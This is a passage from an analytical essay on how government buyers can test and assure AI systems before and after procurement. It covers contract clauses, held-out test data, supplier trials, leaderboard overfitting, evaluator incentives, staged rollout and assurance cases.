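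Suppliers also objected to vague standards, and civil liberties groups partly agreed. The final clause lets the government test for truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) that she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. A supplier can't design for a test that nobody can define, and an official could use such a test to reject a reliable product for political reasons. The Center for Democracy & Technology considered the final version much less open to that abuse than the drafts.

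The clause has been in force for less than seven weeks, so there is no evidence yet that it has prevented a failure. It gives buyers some of the means to test, through access and legal rights, but it doesn't supply experts or test cases. A private buyer can copy the wording, though it may not have the GSA's bargaining power. Even the GSA's power may be limited, since some companies warned during the consultation that they might seek government work through other agencies.

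Public bodies in the European Union can choose to add the EU's model clauses for AI procurement, last updated in March 2025, to their contracts. The version for high-risk systems turns many of the AI Act's requirements for providers into promises to the buyer, including promises on risk management, training data, documentation and human oversight. A city that signs such a contract now can enforce those promises immediately, although the Act's own requirements have been delayed until December 2027 at the earliest. The European clauses also cover systems that the American clause leaves out, such as image classifiers.

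The European clauses leave the buyer and supplier to fill in the required accuracy and how to measure it. A city without experts could easily fill in a useless number. Agencies using the American clause face the same difficulty.

### Test cases the supplier has never seen

Buyer-held test data are cases that the buyer keeps from the supplier, so the supplier can't tune the system to them. Testing on these cases makes the buyer less dependent on the supplier's claims. The cases also come from the buyer's own work, which public benchmarks rarely resemble. M-25-22 requires federal contracts to allow for this kind of testing.

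Test cases are hard to keep secret. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier receives every question when the test begins. The contract should therefore forbid the supplier from storing the questions or training on them, and a careful buyer will keep some cases for a later test. Feedback can also spoil a test. If an agency tells a supplier which 24 of 2,000 claims its system got wrong, the supplier can add a rule for each of them. The system will then score 100 per cent on the same claims but make as many mistakes as before on new ones. The agency can avoid this by giving suppliers one set of cases to learn from and keeping a separate set for the decision.

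In a paid trial, the buyer gives several suppliers a small contract to run their systems on the same cases, then awards the main contract. Payment matters because small firms can't always afford to adapt their systems to a buyer's data for free. Experts may also need less time to mark such a trial than to test each product separately. Suppose a city runs two permit programs on 1,000 past applications, and each program either approves or refuses. They disagree on 120. Exactly one program must be right about each of these, so an expert examines only those and finds that A was right 45 times and B 75 times. If the programs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

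B is therefore very likely the better program, by about three percentage points, but the city still doesn't know whether it is good enough. Both programs may have made the same mistakes on the other 880 applications. An expert could check a random 150 of those, and if the programs were right on all 150, the city could conclude that they were both wrong on fewer than 2 per cent of the 880.

The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video, is the best-known military programme to have used trials between suppliers. Its later results show why winning a trial isn't enough. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Maven's models have presumably improved since then, but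 an army that had bought the best of several such systems would still have had one worse than its own analysts, at least at recognising tanks. A trial should therefore include the buyer's present method as a competitor.

### Shared test platforms

Many buyers can't afford to build their own tests, but shared platforms let them split the cost of computers and specialists. The GSA's USAi, which opened in August 2025, lets federal agencies try models from several developers. An agency can compare models on its own kind of work before it signs a contract, which the cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues often couldn't do. In Britain, the AI Model Arena gives defence buyers a common platform for comparing suppliers' models.

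A shared test suits some of its users better than others. Imagine that a platform reports how many trucks two detectors find:

| | Clear weather | Fog | Overall, with 10% fog | Overall, with 30% fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 98% | 70% | 95.2% | 89.6% |
| Detector Y | 94% | 88% | 93.4% | 92.2% |

If the platform publishes only an overall score, based on fog in 10 per cent of flights, X comes first. But a garrison on a coast where 30 per cent of flights meet fog should buy Y, and it can work this out only if the platform publishes separate results for each condition.

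Suppliers also have more reason to cheat on a test that decides many purchases. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015) how someone could climb a leaderboard without doing the task at all. In one version of their trick, a competitor facing *n* yes-or-no questions submits *k* sheets of random answers and learns the score of each. Most sheets score close to half, but luck puts some slightly above and some slightly below. The competitor reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so that all the sheets are now slightly better than guessing, and then gives each question the answer that most of the sheets gave. The expected score is about

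Φ(0.8 · √(k/n)),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. With 2,000 questions and 500 submissions, the score is Φ(0.4), or about 66 per cent, from a competitor that has never read a question. On new questions it would score 50. A real supplier would more probably do something like this by accident, by keeping whichever changes happened to raise its score. The platform can protect itself by limiting submissions, by reporting a new score only when it is clearly better than the last, and by deciding the final ranking on fresh cases.

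### Outside evaluators and certificates

A buyer without experts can rely on outside ones, as most people do when they buy a kettle. This works only if the evaluator is competent and free to report bad news. If the FTC's account is right, the report that Evolv advertised as independent shows how easily a supplier can restrict that freedom.

The best evidence on who should pay evaluators comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people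 repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories went on to pollute less. AI evaluators may behave differently, and an AI system's error rate is harder to measure than a factory's emissions. But the conflict of interest is the same when a supplier that wants a good report picks its own evaluator.

Choice does harm even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose 60 per cent of products meet a standard, and an evaluator passes 95 per cent of those that do and 20 per cent of those that don't. The chance that a product with a certificate is good is

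(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20) ≈ 88 per cent.

Now suppose each supplier can go to up to three evaluators, whose mistakes are independent, and show buyers only a pass. A bad product gets at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, and the chance that a certified product is good drops to about 75 per cent. A buyer should ask for every evaluation the supplier commissioned, including those it abandoned.

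Certificates can also cover less than an official assumes. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate under it is evidence that the supplier has processes for handling risks and errors, but it doesn't give an error rate for any product. AISI, a government institute, tests for dangers such as hacking. Its tests are valuable to any buyer of an advanced model, but they don't show whether a chatbot understands a particular city's tenancy rules. Any certificate for a model can also go out of date with the next update, so it should name the version and settings that the evaluator tested.

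### Starting small

In a staged introduction, the buyer starts by using the system on a small scale, with people checking its work, and expands its use as good results accumulate. This addresses the second premise because supervised use provides evidence from real operating conditions and limits the harm while that evidence is still sparse.

Suppose an agency has a system draft decisions on 3,000 benefit claims. Experienced staff decide each claim before they look at the draft, and they find no errors in the drafts. By the zero-failure bound, the agency can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system is wrong on fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims. The trial is too small to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000.

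Whether this result is good enough depends on how the system would be used and what would happen when it made a mistake. If the system decided 5,000 claims a week by itself, an error rate at the limit would mean five wrong decisions a week, or 260 a year. An agency might accept that if claimants could appeal quickly and recover their money, but a hospital could not reasonably accept the same error rate in a system that sets doses of a dangerous drug.

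The agency can do much better by keeping a human check. A wrong refusal then reaches a claimant only if the system makes a mistake and the official misses it, so the rate of harm is

(system's error rate) × (share of those errors that officials miss).

To measure the second factor, the agency slips 29 deliberately wrong drafts into the officials' work. If the officials catch all 29, the agency can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. It can then conclude with at least 90 per cent confidence that the combined rate is below 1 in 10,000, after about 3,000 trials instead of 30,000.

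This result holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the agency plants absurd mistakes and the system makes plausible ones, officials will miss a larger share of the real errors than of the planted ones. They may also grow careless after months of correct drafts, so the agency has to keep planting errors. And if they have only a minute for each claim, they may sign with little checking.

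After *n* uses without a failure, the next *m* uses will produce at most about 3*m*/*n* failures on average, if the true failure rate is no higher than the bound of about 3/*n*. Under that condition, an agency that doubles its total at each stage can expect at most about three failures per stage. Starting from 3,000 uses, it would add 3,000, then 6,000, then 12,000. Four doublings without a failure would bring the total to 48,000, which is more than enough for a limit of 1 in 10,000. But only checked uses count towards the total, and at three minutes each, 48,000 checks take 2,400 hours. If the agency saves money by checking one claim in five, it needs five times as many claims to learn as much.

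The agency also needs a fallback, because the GSA clause's right of suspension can be worthless without one. An agency that receives 5,000 claims a week but has kept only enough staff to decide 1,500 will add 3,500 claims to its backlog each week the system is off, so its managers will be under pressure to leave a faulty system running. The business case for the purchase should include the annual cost of keeping more trained staff.

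Staged introduction works badly when the early uses don't resemble the later ones. A trial in spring won't include the claims that follow a winter flood, and fraudsters may not bother with a system until it handles large sums. Staging works worst for weapons, because an enemy can study the weapon during its first, limited use, and a supervisor may have no time to correct a mistake before someone dies. An army can still start where errors do least harm, for example by letting a targeting model search recorded video before it advises a commander in battle. The people affected by the first stage bear a risk for the benefit of those who come later, which is a good reason to tell them and give them an easy way to ask for a human decision.

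### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The oil, rail and defence industries have used such arguments, usually called safety cases, for decades. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published guidance on building them for machine-learning components. A buyer can use an assurance case to judge how far inspection, testing and the supplier's word together support a claim about the system.

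For the benefits agency, the main claim might be that fewer than 1 in 10,000 claims ends in a wrong refusal that officials fail to correct. That claim depends on several others:

- The system is wrong less than once in 1,000 claims. The evidence is the supervised trial.
- Future claims will resemble those in the trial. The evidence is a comparison of claims by office, type and season.
- Officials miss fewer than one error in ten. The evidence is the planted errors.
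- The system in service is the one from the trial. The evidence is a checksum, or repeated tests if the supplier runs the model.
- The agency will notice if any of this changes. The evidence is its monitoring plan and a rehearsal of the fallback.

Writing the argument down this way exposes its weak points. A reviewer can see that an excellent test result is no help if nobody has compared winter claims with summer ones. It also discourages overconfidence. If the agency is 95 per cent sure of each of the five claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25 per cent, so its confidence in the whole argument could be as low as 75 per cent. Each further claim the argument needs lowers confidence in the conclusion, although separate evidence for the same claim raises confidence in that claim.

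An assurance case also depends on the honesty of the people who write it. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have uncovered the dangers that led to the fire. He found that the company had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and that most of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. The defence ministry had paid for the safety case, and an independent adviser was content for it to be signed off.

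An agency buying an AI system could easily repeat that mistake, because a language model can now produce a long, well-organised assurance case in minutes. The agency should give the case to someone whose job is to find flaws in it and who gains nothing from the purchase. That reviewer could ask what result would have led the agency to reject the product, because if no result would have, the evidence did not influence the decision.

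### Declining to buy, and whether the standard has dropped

A buyer can always meet a duty not to use an unsafe system by not using a system at all. This option is easy to forget once a project has a budget and a deadline. Federal officials chose it when they retired the software that looked for suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses. Waiting is especially useful with AI because other buyers gain experience quickly and the same money may buy a better system next year, but it doesn't work if every buyer waits for another to go first.

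Declining to buy a system also carries risk. If officials working alone wrongly refuse 4 per cent of claims, and good evidence shows that a system would wrongly refuse fewer than 2 per cent, rejecting the system leaves more people without money they are owed. The buyer should hold its present method to the same standard of evidence as the new one, but many agencies can't because they have never measured their own errors.

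A critic could object that every option short of refusing to buy lowers the standard. The buyer's duty was to have grounds for confidence that the system is safe and reliable. It has instead negotiated for "reasonable efforts", trusted a certificate and asked its staff to watch for mistakes, none of which makes the system itself more reliable.

The objection is right about reliability, since the shop's $50 limit doesn't make its refund agent more accurate. But the limit does make the agent safer, because it reduces the harm from the agent's mistakes. The benefits agency also kept its standard, because it set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for uncorrected wrong refusals and then found a combination of software and staff that met it. The agency would have lowered its standard if it had run 3,000 trials, found that they supported only 1 in 1,000, and then claimed that this had been its limit from the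 start. Outsiders can tell these cases apart if the buyer publishes its limit before it sees the results.

Some purchases allow no such combination. An interceptor that must fire within two seconds leaves no time for an official to check its choice, and its designers can't limit the damage if it hits an airliner. A defence ministry can restrict where and when the interceptor is switched on and test it heavily under those conditions. If the evidence still falls short, the ministry must either reject the interceptor or accept more risk than it otherwise would, and an army under missile attack may have good reason to accept that risk. The ministry should then openly record that it lowered its standard instead of describing the interceptor as proven.
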